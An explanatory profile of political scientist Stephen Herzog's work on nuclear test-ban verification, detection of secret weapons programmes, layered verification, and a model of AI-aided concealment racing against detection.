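# Stephen Herzog on nuclear verification, the test ban and agreements on AI

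## Who Stephen Herzog is and what verification does

Stephen Herzog is a political scientist who studies how governments limit nuclear weapons and how they check on one another. He directs the Vermont office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute at Middlebury, and is editor-in-chief of its academic journal, *The Nonproliferation Review*. Throughout his work on arms control, he asks how states that distrust each other can check each other's promises, and how new technology changes the answer. For most of his career he focused on promises about nuclear tests and bombs. More recently he has written about artificial intelligence, largely because it may help a government build a weapon in secret and may also help other governments find out.

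### From the test ban to Middlebury

Herzog came to the subject through government. According to his biography at Harvard's Belfer Center, he managed treaty verification programmes at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency inside the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. There he directed scientific engagements in support of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the 1996 agreement that bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. He then took a doctorate in political science at Yale, with fellowships at Harvard between 2019 and 2021, and worked as a lecturer and senior researcher at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, before moving to Middlebury.

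This unusual mixture affects how much weight to give him on different points. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that a working verification system needs technical experts to make the checks feasible and diplomats to negotiate them. Herzog has worked where the two groups meet. In his early writing on the test ban, he worries about missing sensors, but just as much about countries with nobody trained to read the monitoring data, which is the sort of problem a programme manager notices. His research methods (archives, interviews with officials, survey experiments) suit questions about why states join treaties and how they behave once they have joined.

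He can't use those methods to work out how small an explosion a seismometer can detect, or how fast AI models will improve. On the test ban, he relies on a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. On AI, he and his co-author David Allison, another political scientist, rely on the technical literature, like everyone else outside the laboratories. His claims about sensors and models are therefore about as reliable as the studies behind them, though he can draw on his own experience when he writes about institutions. He is also an advocate. In *The Nuclear Test Ban*, Herzog (2017) urges the United States to ratify the treaty he used to work on, which is worth keeping in mind when he calls its monitoring excellent.

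### What it takes to check a promise

Verification starts with the wording of the pledge. Nobody could check a pledge "not to threaten our neighbours", because the two sides would never agree on what counts as a threat. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 could be checked because it required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Mayhew and colleagues retell the treaty's history, which includes every step of the verification process.

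The obligation was to destroy the missiles and their launchers. The observable sign of a breach was a banned missile or launcher that still existed after its owner should have destroyed it. Inspectors collected data by visiting the elimination sites and the missile bases that the two sides had listed. Each government also used its national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. Each then had to judge what the evidence showed, and a joint commission met to discuss doubts. The treaty broke down at the last step, the response. Each side accused the other of cheating, the commission could not settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise such complaints early and in private, because positions harden once a quarrel is public. The episode also shows that inspection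 rights guarantee little by themselves, because somebody still has to decide what the evidence means and what to do about it.

This is why it helps to distinguish monitoring from verification, though people often use the words as synonyms. Monitoring means collecting data on what states do, using sensors, satellites or inspectors. Verification means judging, from that data and other evidence, whether a state is keeping its agreement. Recording a tremor with a seismometer is monitoring. Concluding that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, that a particular government set it off, and that the government thereby broke a treaty is verification. Sensor data can contribute to that conclusion but can never settle it.

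Herzog stresses that under the test ban, an international organisation gathers and distributes the data, while the member states decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. He contrasts this organisation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civilian nuclear plants and has far more autonomy.

Specialists usually expect verification to catch any militarily significant breach, meaning one big enough to give the cheating state a real advantage, in time for others to do something about it. No arms control treaty would pass if verification had to catch every violation. Herzog (2025) uses the test of military significance in *Layered Verification*, a report on how to keep a future world without nuclear weapons from rearming, where he speaks of "detecting and deterring militarily significant non-compliance". He accepts that verification will be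 costly and imperfect, but argues that it can still bring the risk down to a level that governments find politically acceptable.

A treaty with a lower limit needs better monitoring, because smaller violations matter. Ten hidden warheads under a treaty that allows 1,550 would add about 0.6 per cent to a state's permitted force, which would not change the other side's war plans. If every state had disarmed, the same ten warheads would make their owner the only nuclear power in the world.

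Timing matters as much as size. If a government needs a year to build a bomb and inspectors discover the project after fourteen months, the treaty has failed even though they detected the breach. Checks can also deter cheating, because a government that expects to be caught halfway, and to face sanctions or worse without having a bomb, has good reason not to start. So the checks don't have to be perfect to be useful, but they must be good enough that a government planning to cheat believes they work.

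The standard's weak point is the word "acceptable". No instrument can measure how much risk a parliament should tolerate, and a treaty's opponents can always demand certainty, knowing that nobody can provide it.

### Explosions, material and counted weapons

The term "nuclear verification" covers several techniques, and the main agreements use inspectors and instruments to check quite different things.

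The CTBT bans nuclear explosions, so verifying it means detecting an event. An explosion shakes the ground, sends sound through air or water, and may release radioactive particles and gases, and a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories is meant to detect these signs. The treaty doesn't limit how many bombs a country owns, so a state could design, build and store warheads for decades without breaking it, as long as it set none of them off. An earlier test ban was also narrowed to what the parties could check. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a complete ban, but, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty they concluded in 1963 therefore left underground testing legal and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could look for with its own means.

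Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges member states without nuclear weapons to place all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes under these checks. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, take samples, and leave seals and cameras. Inspectors track the material because producing enriched uranium or plutonium takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas the last stages of making a weapon can take place in a small laboratory, as Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

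An inspector who audits declared material learns little about a plant that the state never declared. Iraq exploited this gap on a large scale, and safeguards largely missed its secret programme before it came to light in 1991. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that consent to it.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow cover objects that can be counted. The 1972 interim agreement, SALT I, barred new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and both sides verified compliance using only national technical means. More ambitious treaties brought more intrusive checks. START I, signed in 1991, had a 74-page protocol on inspections and included continuous monitoring at missile factories.

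New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it provided for extensive on-site inspections. Isachenkov and Keaten (2026) report in *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests* that the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries openly wanted its defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the numerical limits anyway, but there were no longer inspectors to check them.

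The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to join disarmament talks, saying its arsenal is not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. As a result, the two largest arsenals have no caps for the first time in more than half a century, Isachenkov and Keaten note.

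Nothing has replaced it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, and casts doubt on whether treaties from the age of two superpowers can be a model for a world with three nuclear "peers". Mayhew and colleagues worry that, with no negotiations going on, fewer people may know how to negotiate verification when governments next want a treaty.

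### What Herzog has written, 2017 to 2026

Herzog's publications follow roughly the same path, from explosions to material and then to technologies that could upset the methods for watching either. (A good part of his output lies elsewhere, in surveys of public opinion on nuclear weapons, including one in 24 countries.)

Herzog published his 2017 article on the test ban as a doctoral student. It lists technical steps that the United States could take whether or not the Senate ratified the treaty. Most of them involve finishing the monitoring network and training more people to use its data. By 2020 he was writing about the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants that makes reactor fuel and can also make material for bombs. In a 2024 article, he and Dominika Kunertova examined how NATO deals with new military technologies. Allison and Herzog later cite this article when they argue that many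 of these technologies are developed to meet commercial demand, with little regard for the spread of nuclear weapons.

Three longer works came out in 2025. *Atomic Backfires*, a volume he co-edited for MIT Press, collects cases in which well-meant nuclear policies made matters worse. His own chapter is about treaties with many members. In *Nuclear Threats*, a New Frontiers podcast interview, he explains that states fear being bound while a rival stays free, so negotiators write rules that keep a treaty from taking effect until every important country joins. Any one of those countries, he says, can then hold up the treaty. *Layered Verification*, published in August, proposes overlapping checks on countries whose civilian nuclear industry would let them build a bomb quickly. The article with Allison, in the journal *Risk Analysis*, models a race between technologies that help hide a weapons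 programme and technologies that help find one. It won a best paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis, according to his Center for Nonproliferation Studies biography.

Herzog's 2026 essays turn from analysis to proposals. In June, he and four colleagues published seven principles for governing AI in nuclear and biological security, based on a conference the center held in April at Asilomar, California. In July, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argued in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* for "anticipatory" arms control, meaning restraint agreed before a technology takes a military form or becomes hard to restrict. *From Proliferation to Restraint*, also from 2026, considers how AI is changing the politics of weapons of mass destruction. Herzog has also proposed a six-month pilot in which the United States and China would test whether AI can improve the protection of civilian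 nuclear material against theft, sabotage and terrorism. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists this proposal among his contributions to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Herzog's work on AI centres on nuclear and biological weapons. He asks whether AI could help a state build or conceal a bomb, whether it could make a dangerous pathogen easier to engineer, how it might affect a decision to use nuclear weapons, and what it could do for inspectors. Verifying a treaty that limited AI itself, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a model, is a separate problem. Shaw and colleagues give a reason for caution about such a treaty, writing that AI "fits poorly" with the older kind, which constrained things that states could define, limit and monitor.

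## How the nuclear test ban is monitored and inspected

On 9 September 2016 North Korea set off its fifth nuclear explosion, under a mountain at its Punggye-ri test site. Lassina Zerbo was then head of the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that builds and runs the test ban's monitoring system. Herzog recounts that within hours of the test, Zerbo announced that 25 stations were already contributing to the analysis. The monitoring worked as the treaty's drafters had intended, but the later steps, a vote and a search of the site, could not follow because the treaty is not in force.

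### From a tremor to a bulletin

An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, and analysts work out where the waves started by comparing when they reach different seismic stations. The shape of the signal helps analysts tell a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces much more sideways shaking. Herzog (2018) points out in *After the Summit* that North Korea is a fairly easy case because it has few natural earthquakes.

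Seismic stations make up about half of the International Monitoring System (IMS). Primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, and auxiliary stations send it on request. The table lists the whole planned network.

| Facilities | Planned | What they can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Where and when the ground shook, how strongly, and usually whether an explosion was the cause | Whether the explosive was nuclear or chemical |
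| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Explosions under water, whose sound crosses whole oceans | Whether the explosive was nuclear; much about events far inland |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Explosions in the air, from sound too low for people to hear | Whether the explosive was nuclear; most deeply buried explosions |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases from a nuclear explosion | The exact place and time; anything at all if the debris stays underground |
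| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | More detail about samples from the stations | Anything the stations failed to collect |

A large enough chemical explosion shakes the ground much as a small nuclear bomb does, so proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive debris, which Herzog calls the "smoking gun". But debris is the least dependable part of the evidence. A well-sealed tunnel may leak very little, the wind affects which stations the gas reaches, and the most useful gases decay within days or weeks. After North Korea's test of February 2013, stations detected radioactive xenon that probably came from it, but only weeks later.

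According to Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the British government has argued that no known remote method can prove beyond doubt that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. This would matter a great deal if a government denied testing, but it hardly mattered in September 2016, when North Korea announced its test.

All the data goes to the International Data Centre in Vienna, whose analysts combine it and issue bulletins of the events they find. Authorised users in the member states receive the bulletins and the raw data, and the centre's job ends there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a US government commentary on the treaty's verification rules, notes that the CTBTO's staff may not even recommend a conclusion about whether a state has complied.

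Each government therefore needs its own analysts to interpret the data. They usually work in a national data centre, an institute that receives and analyses the data for its country. A government without one has to rely on others to judge what caused a tremor.

### Thirty votes and a search

If the treaty were in force, a government that suspected a secret test could ask the other state for an explanation, due within 48 hours, or immediately request an on-site inspection. It could base the request on IMS data, its own national technical means, or both. Some negotiators wanted to exclude national means because only a few countries have good ones, but the United States insisted on allowing them, according to the commentary from the Federation of American Scientists.

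The deadlines are short because some traces of an explosion fade quickly. The accused state would have 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council of 51 member states would have 96 hours to decide, and the inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request.

An inspection needs 30 votes in favour from the council, a rule that negotiators argued about for a long time. Some wanted every inspection to go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, while others wanted the council to approve each one first, in some cases by a two-thirds majority. Under the compromise, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members could block an inspection by not voting. This makes it easy for a government that doesn't understand the data, or doesn't want to offend the accused country, to avoid taking a side.

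The inspectors would start with the least intrusive methods. Within 25 days they would send the council a progress report, and they could continue unless a majority voted to end the inspection. The inspection could last up to 60 days, plus up to 70 more if the council agreed. Drilling for radioactive samples would need a separate majority vote. The inspected state could restrict access to sensitive places, but it would then have to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The final report would describe what the inspectors found and how much access the state gave them.

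### Rehearsals, and why there has been no real inspection

The CTBTO has practised all this in three large field exercises. For the first, in Kazakhstan in 2008, and the second, in Jordan in 2014, the organisers used IMS data to define the mock search area. The CTBTO scheduled the third, in Namibia, for 10 October to 20 November 2026 and shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that the teams had to search some 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted.

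Robert Floyd, who now heads the CTBTO, described a mock inspection to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). One group played the inspectors, another played the state under inspection, and others played the governments that had asked for the search. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. The site contained no nuclear material.

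Exercises like these can show whether the equipment works in a desert and whether the procedures make sense, but not how inspectors would fare against a government that had really tested a bomb and spent months preparing to hide the fact.

Nobody has run a real inspection because the treaty's inspection powers, and the Executive Council that would use them, will exist only once the treaty enters into force. For that, it must be ratified by all 44 listed states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. In 2017 Herzog counted eight holdouts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. There are now nine, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The ninth is Russia, which rescinded its ratification, according to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing*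 from CISAC, a Stanford research centre.

Support outside this group has grown. In 2017, Herzog reported 183 signatures and 166 ratifications. By late 2025, some 187 countries had signed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, last updated in April 2026, lists 178 ratifications. The treaty is no closer to taking effect, because that depends only on ratification by the 44. Until then, signatories have a duty under international law not to defeat its purpose, and CISAC argues that the United States could not lawfully test without first withdrawing its signature.

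### What Herzog wanted to do without the Senate

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when the IMS had no certified stations. By the start of 2017, 285 of its 337 facilities were certified. Herzog intended the proposals in his 2017 article to go ahead whatever the Senate did.

Herzog wanted the monitoring network finished first. Of the 52 facilities without certification, 17 were installed, 17 were under construction and 18 were being planned. Some were late because they were on remote islands or in Antarctica. The more troubling delays were political, in countries that had not ratified the treaty, including Egypt, Iran and Pakistan. Herzog suggested that the United States press its partners and offer them engineers.

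Host countries own and operate the existing stations, so the CTBTO needs a facility agreement with each host to settle matters such as access, upgrades and operator training. Only 45 of the 89 host countries had signed one, and 38 of the agreements were in force. The United States, which hosted the most stations, had no agreement. Herzog wanted it to conclude one, partly to protect the flow of data and partly to set an example for other hosts.

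The treaty also fixes the location of every station, which makes gaps in coverage hard to fill. Herzog proposed filling them through a neglected provision for Cooperating National Facilities, which lets a country build a monitoring station at its own expense, have the CTBTO certify it, and supply extra data. Israeli scientists had shown in 2000 that existing stations in Israel and Jordan could help the IMS locate events in the Middle East more precisely. But in 2017 there were no Cooperating National Facilities, and member states were still debating whether the data centre could use the extra data in its analyses.

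More data would be of little use to governments that couldn't interpret it. Only 129 countries had national data centres, and 137 had anyone with access to the CTBTO's data portal. Herzog proposed more American training, so that countries would vote on inspections based on analysis. To attract countries with no interest in nuclear explosions, he pointed to the data's other uses. The same stations help with tsunami warnings, and they tracked the fallout from the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011. A seismologist who learns to use the data for earthquake maps can also examine a suspicious tremor.

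Researchers outside government had to apply for archived data event by event and could not publish it in raw form. Herzog's last proposal was to open the archive to universities and companies after a delay long enough to make the data useless for monitoring current events.

The best argument for most of these ideas is that they would improve the monitoring whether or not the treaty ever takes effect. Herzog's more ambitious hope was that scientific cooperation would build pressure for ratification from below, but events since then give this little support. None of the eight holdouts has ratified, and Russia has joined them. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems also threaten the monitoring.

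### An invitation to Punggye-ri

In 2018 Herzog saw a chance to get the CTBTO's inspectors onto a real test site without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. That April, Kim Jong Un had announced a halt to nuclear tests and the closure of the Punggye-ri site. On 24 May, North Korea blew up the site's tunnel entrances as journalists watched from 500 metres away, with no outside experts present. Satellite pictures showed that the entrances were destroyed, but the tunnels behind them may have survived.

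Herzog wrote two articles about this, one just before the June summit between Kim and Donald Trump in Singapore and one just after it. He proposed that North Korea sign and ratify the CTBT and let the CTBTO verify the closure. Herzog (2018), in *A Way Forward With North Korea*, acknowledges that the treaty doesn't allow inspections before it enters into force, but observes that Kim could simply invite the inspectors. They could look for hidden cavities and cables with ground-penetrating radar and with magnetic and gravity measurements, and then leave sensors behind to watch the site. (The idea was in the air. 38 North's *Make North Korea’s Nuclear Test Pause Permanent* (2018) had made a similar proposal in May.)

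He thought Kim might agree, because Kim had said that North Korea no longer needed tests. Agreeing would still have been a real concession. North Korea had carried out six tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States, and it almost certainly lacked the computers to simulate more. Without further tests, it would struggle to make its warheads lighter or to put several on one missile.

Herzog also argued that joining the test ban would expose Kim to harsher penalties if he changed his mind. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea for its first test, in 2006, after it had joined and then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan, which had never joined that treaty, received only a reprimand for their tests in 1998. Three countries are a small sample, and the argument also gives governments a reason not to join. If breaking a treaty is worse than staying out of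 it, a government that may want to test again should stay out.

Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea, the CTBT, and (maybe?) the end of the nuclear-testing era* notes that Pyongyang refused an American demand for free access to its territory in 2008 and never joined the chemical weapons ban, which allows inspections at short notice. It hasn't joined the CTBT either. Even so, North Korea had not conducted a nuclear test since September 2017 when National Security Journal published *Will the U.S. Restart Nuclear Tests*, after October 2025.

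Herzog was too confident when he wrote, "If Kim is hiding something at Punggye-ri, the CTBTO will find it." The CTBTO had by then searched for planted evidence in two exercises with friendly hosts, which did not guarantee that it would find anything North Korea was hiding.

### Very small and muffled explosions

The oldest objection to the test ban is that a determined state could cheat without getting caught. It could keep its explosions very small or hide a test among the routine blasts of a mine. It could also use a method called decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock.

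Herzog cites the 2012 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that evading both the IMS and other countries' national technical means would be extremely difficult even for advanced nuclear states. In 2018 he added that there was "no convincing evidence" that any state could confidently use decoupling or mine masking to hide a test.

Chalmers and Wingo report the study's finding that a state that wanted to be 90 per cent sure of escaping detection by the IMS seismic network would have to keep its explosion below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. On-site inspectors would very probably find evidence of any explosion above about that size. By comparison, some estimates put North Korea's 2017 test at 280,000 tons.

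A cautious cheat could use the 90 per cent figure to judge what size of test is safe, but the network might still miss larger explosions. Explosions far below 100 tons can also be useful. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that a few tens of kilograms might be enough to recheck an old warhead design, although major improvements would probably require larger tests, which the IMS is more likely to detect.

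The National Academy's reply is good if the aim is to stop militarily important tests, but the treaty bans every nuclear explosion. The United States interprets this as a ban on any self-sustaining supercritical chain reaction, a standard known as "zero yield". No network of distant sensors can verify compliance with that standard, because very small explosions can escape detection. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 are about explosions of that size.

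The US State Department concluded in 2021 that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very low-yield tests, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. At the end of October 2025, Trump announced that the United States would test its own weapons "on an equal basis". Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for the time being. The United States also voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the test ban, according to ISSI, a Pakistani research institute. The administration has ruled out asking the Senate to ratify the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

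Supporters of Trump's position say intelligence supports it. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes Senator Tom Cotton as saying the CIA had concluded that Russia and China had exceeded the zero-yield standard. Both countries deny it, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places the alleged test at Lop Nur, China's test site. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charges "outright lies".

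A second official, Christopher Yeaw, put the seismic magnitude at 2.75. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* equates this to a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons in solid contact with hard rock, or a larger one if the Chinese had muffled it by setting it off in a cavity. For a 300-ton explosion to produce that magnitude, the cavity would have had to weaken the signal roughly thirtyfold.

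Floyd confirmed that the IMS had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans gave. But they were far below 500 tonnes, the level at which the network can confidently judge an event's cause, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna.

Herzog made his remarks on decoupling years before this accusation. If the Americans are right, China tried to conceal a test but failed to hide it from American intelligence, which fits his claim that no state could count on concealing one. The sensors also picked up tremors much smaller than the National Academy's 100-ton figure, but the public data don't show what caused them. An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the question, but there was no Executive Council to order one. PISM (2026), a Polish institute, judges that after so many years the dispute is hard to resolve objectively in either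 side's favour.

On 30 September 2026 Herzog's former employer, the National Nuclear Security Administration, set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The explosion imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear test, according to Trevithick (2026) in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Knowing more about the signals from such explosions would help analysts detect them, though they would still need radioactive debris to prove that an explosion was nuclear.

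## Finding secret weapons programmes as technology changes

A government can build a nuclear weapon without exploding one, leaving the test-ban stations nothing to record. Other states then have to notice signs of the preparations, such as unusual purchases, material missing from a plant's accounts, or a building that gives off more heat than it should. These signs are harder to recognise than an explosion because an ordinary nuclear industry uses much of what a bomb programme needs.

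### Countries that could build a bomb

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, usually because of its civilian nuclear industry. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the complete fuel cycle and have not built a weapon. These countries are breaking no rule, because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel under safeguards is legal even though its owner could also use it to make material for a bomb.

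How much governments worry about another country's nuclear latency depends on which country it is. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* observes that few people worry much about Germany's part in Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, while Iran's nuclear capabilities cause great concern. It also argues that some latency will always remain, and that truly irreversible disarmament is therefore an illusion.

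In *Layered Verification*, Herzog argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, it would not be enough to monitor the countries that used to have them, because a country with an advanced civilian industry might also be able to build a bomb. He proposes interlocking checks on the countries most capable of doing so, some international and others specific to one country, which together should expose an attempt to build a weapon.

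Checks interlock when evading one exposes a government to another. If it takes nuclear material from a declared plant, inspectors may find a gap in the accounts. It can avoid the inspectors by building a secret plant, but then it has to buy equipment, and intelligence agencies search trade and shipping records for suspicious orders. Once the plant is running, satellites may detect its heat.

Each extra check adds less confidence than the one before. If, for illustration, every check had an even chance of exposing a secret programme and the checks failed independently, one check would catch half of all programmes, two would catch 75 per cent, three about 88 per cent and four about 94 per cent. The fourth adds only about six percentage points, though it may cost as much as the first. Real checks would do worse than this because they can fail together. For example, two checks that depend on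 the same informant would both fail if the informant lied.

Herzog argues that layered verification would ultimately cost less than maintaining today's nuclear deterrents. That may be true for the world as a whole, but the savings would go to the countries that scrapped their arsenals, while countries that never had any would face much of the intrusion. A state that could build nuclear weapons quickly, but has kept its promise not to for decades, could reasonably ask why it should accept closer scrutiny.

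### Why the chance of getting caught matters

Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging, hiding and sprinting to explain how detection affects a government's choices. A government that hedges builds up its abilities legally and puts off deciding whether to build a weapon. One that hides pursues the bomb in secret until it can reveal a finished arsenal. One that sprints races for a weapon without trying hard to conceal it. A hedger may start hiding if it thinks detection has weakened. Better detection usually encourages caution, but it can also push a government that is already hiding to sprint before others stop it.

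New technology could change these calculations in both directions. Proliferation-enabling technologies, such as advanced manufacturing, simulation software and AI, make a secret programme easier to run. AI matters most in their argument because it might supply expertise that a state would otherwise need from scarce specialists. Companies want models that are good at mathematics, coding and science in general, and some of that ability may carry over to bomb design, even though companies have no commercial interest in it.

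Technologies that improve detection include thermal satellites and software that searches images or trade data for anomalies. The CTBTO, for example, uses machine learning to help tell earthquakes from explosions. But governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after crises, as they did with the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The exposure of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan likewise led to closer analysis of trade and shipping. Even a promising tool may go unused for years while officials argue about sovereignty and commercial secrecy or wait for it to be validated.

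### The race as a formula

In their 2025 article, Allison and Herzog turn this contest into a model. Its central quantity is the Relative Advantage Index (RAI), which is concealment capability, P, minus detection capability, D, at time t:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

They start concealment at 20 points and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30. Only the gap between the two numbers and how quickly it changes matter, because the points don't measure anything physical.

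Concealment follows an S-curve, with t in years and g as the growth rate:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

It grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at 120, because even superb design advice can't remove the need for material and machinery. Detection rises in steps, gaining 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7 in the ordinary case.

The index then determines the probability that others detect an attempt:

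Probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 is a floor. However good concealment becomes, others still find one programme in ten, perhaps through a defector or a lucky photograph. When the two sides are level, the probability is 55 per cent. It is 98 per cent when concealment is 10 points behind and only 12 per cent when it is 10 points ahead, so the formula works almost like a switch. (An earlier equation in the article has the opposite sign, which would make detection easier as concealment improved. The later equation and the proof in the appendix have it the right way round, and this version gives the published results for the basic scenarios.)

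The model's last input is how often states start secret weapons programmes. It assumes a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years, based on ten capable states each having a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one in any given year. As a check, a count of the secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, leaving out those that began before 1991, gives a rate of about 0.06. This is close to the assumed rate, but the count can't include programmes that nobody found.

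Hardly any attempts escape detection while detection is ahead, but nine in ten do once concealment overtakes it. At 0.05 attempts a year, that makes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts a year. In most of the results, the expected total of undetected attempts is therefore about 0.045 times the number of years that concealment is ahead.

If AI growth is slow, with concealment capability initially doubling every three years, concealment overtakes detection after 6.27 years. That leaves 3.73 years of the decade, so the expected number of undetected attempts is 3.73 × 0.045, or about 0.17, and the chance of at least one is 16 per cent. If capability initially doubles every seven months, concealment overtakes detection after about 1.07 years. The expected number of undetected attempts then rises to 0.40, and the chance of at least one to 33 per cent.

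### What better detectors achieve

Allison and Herzog then add a "moonshot", a crash programme that makes the detectors more discriminating and raises detection by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6. The table's figures for attempts are their published results. The figures for years follow from their formulas, though they work out only the slow cases in full.

| AI growth (initial doubling time) | Detectors | Year concealment takes the lead | Undetected attempts in ten years | The same, with opportunism |
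|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (3 years) | Ordinary | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Slow (3 years) | Upgraded | 10.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Moderate (25 months) | Ordinary | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Moderate (25 months) | Upgraded | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast (7 months) | Ordinary | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| Fast (7 months) | Upgraded | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The upgrades remove nearly all the risk within the decade if growth is slow, but they achieve almost nothing if it is fast, because they delay the crossing by only about four months. By the time the second upgrade raises detection to 72 in year 3, concealment has already reached 105. A late upgrade has to be enormous to make any difference, so the article recommends acting early over acting on a larger scale.

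The last column allows for governments that may attempt a secret programme only if concealment gets far enough ahead of detection. In this version, the attempt rate rises towards four times its starting level, with most of the increase coming when concealment leads by around 40 points. With fast growth, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 1.44, or 0.90 with upgraded detectors.

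In this case, the upgrades help almost entirely by discouraging governments from starting secret programmes. They hardly improve detection, because with either set of detectors, concealment is so far ahead for most of the decade that the chance of detection stays at its 10 per cent floor. But they cut concealment's final lead from 61 points to 38, so fewer governments are tempted to try. For this to happen in reality, leaders would have to notice the difference between two levels of advantage that nobody can measure, at a time when detectors would miss nine programmes in ten either way.

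### How far to trust the numbers

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking about the race and don't claim that it predicts the future. They had no historical precedent for the opportunism settings, so they chose values that seemed plausible. In their tests, raising the setting from 1 to 5 more than doubles the risk. They also leave out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, which they recognise as crucial to any real decision to seek a bomb. A security guarantee that keeps one frightened government from starting a weapons programme could do more to reduce the risk than a new satellite.

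Some of the conclusions also follow directly from the assumptions. In the model, AI steadily improves concealment, while detection improves only through two or three upgrades of fixed size. The authors have historical reasons for this contrast, and they acknowledge that AI might greatly improve surveillance too. But the finding that fast AI growth overwhelms the detectors depends on the assumption that detection doesn't speed up as well.

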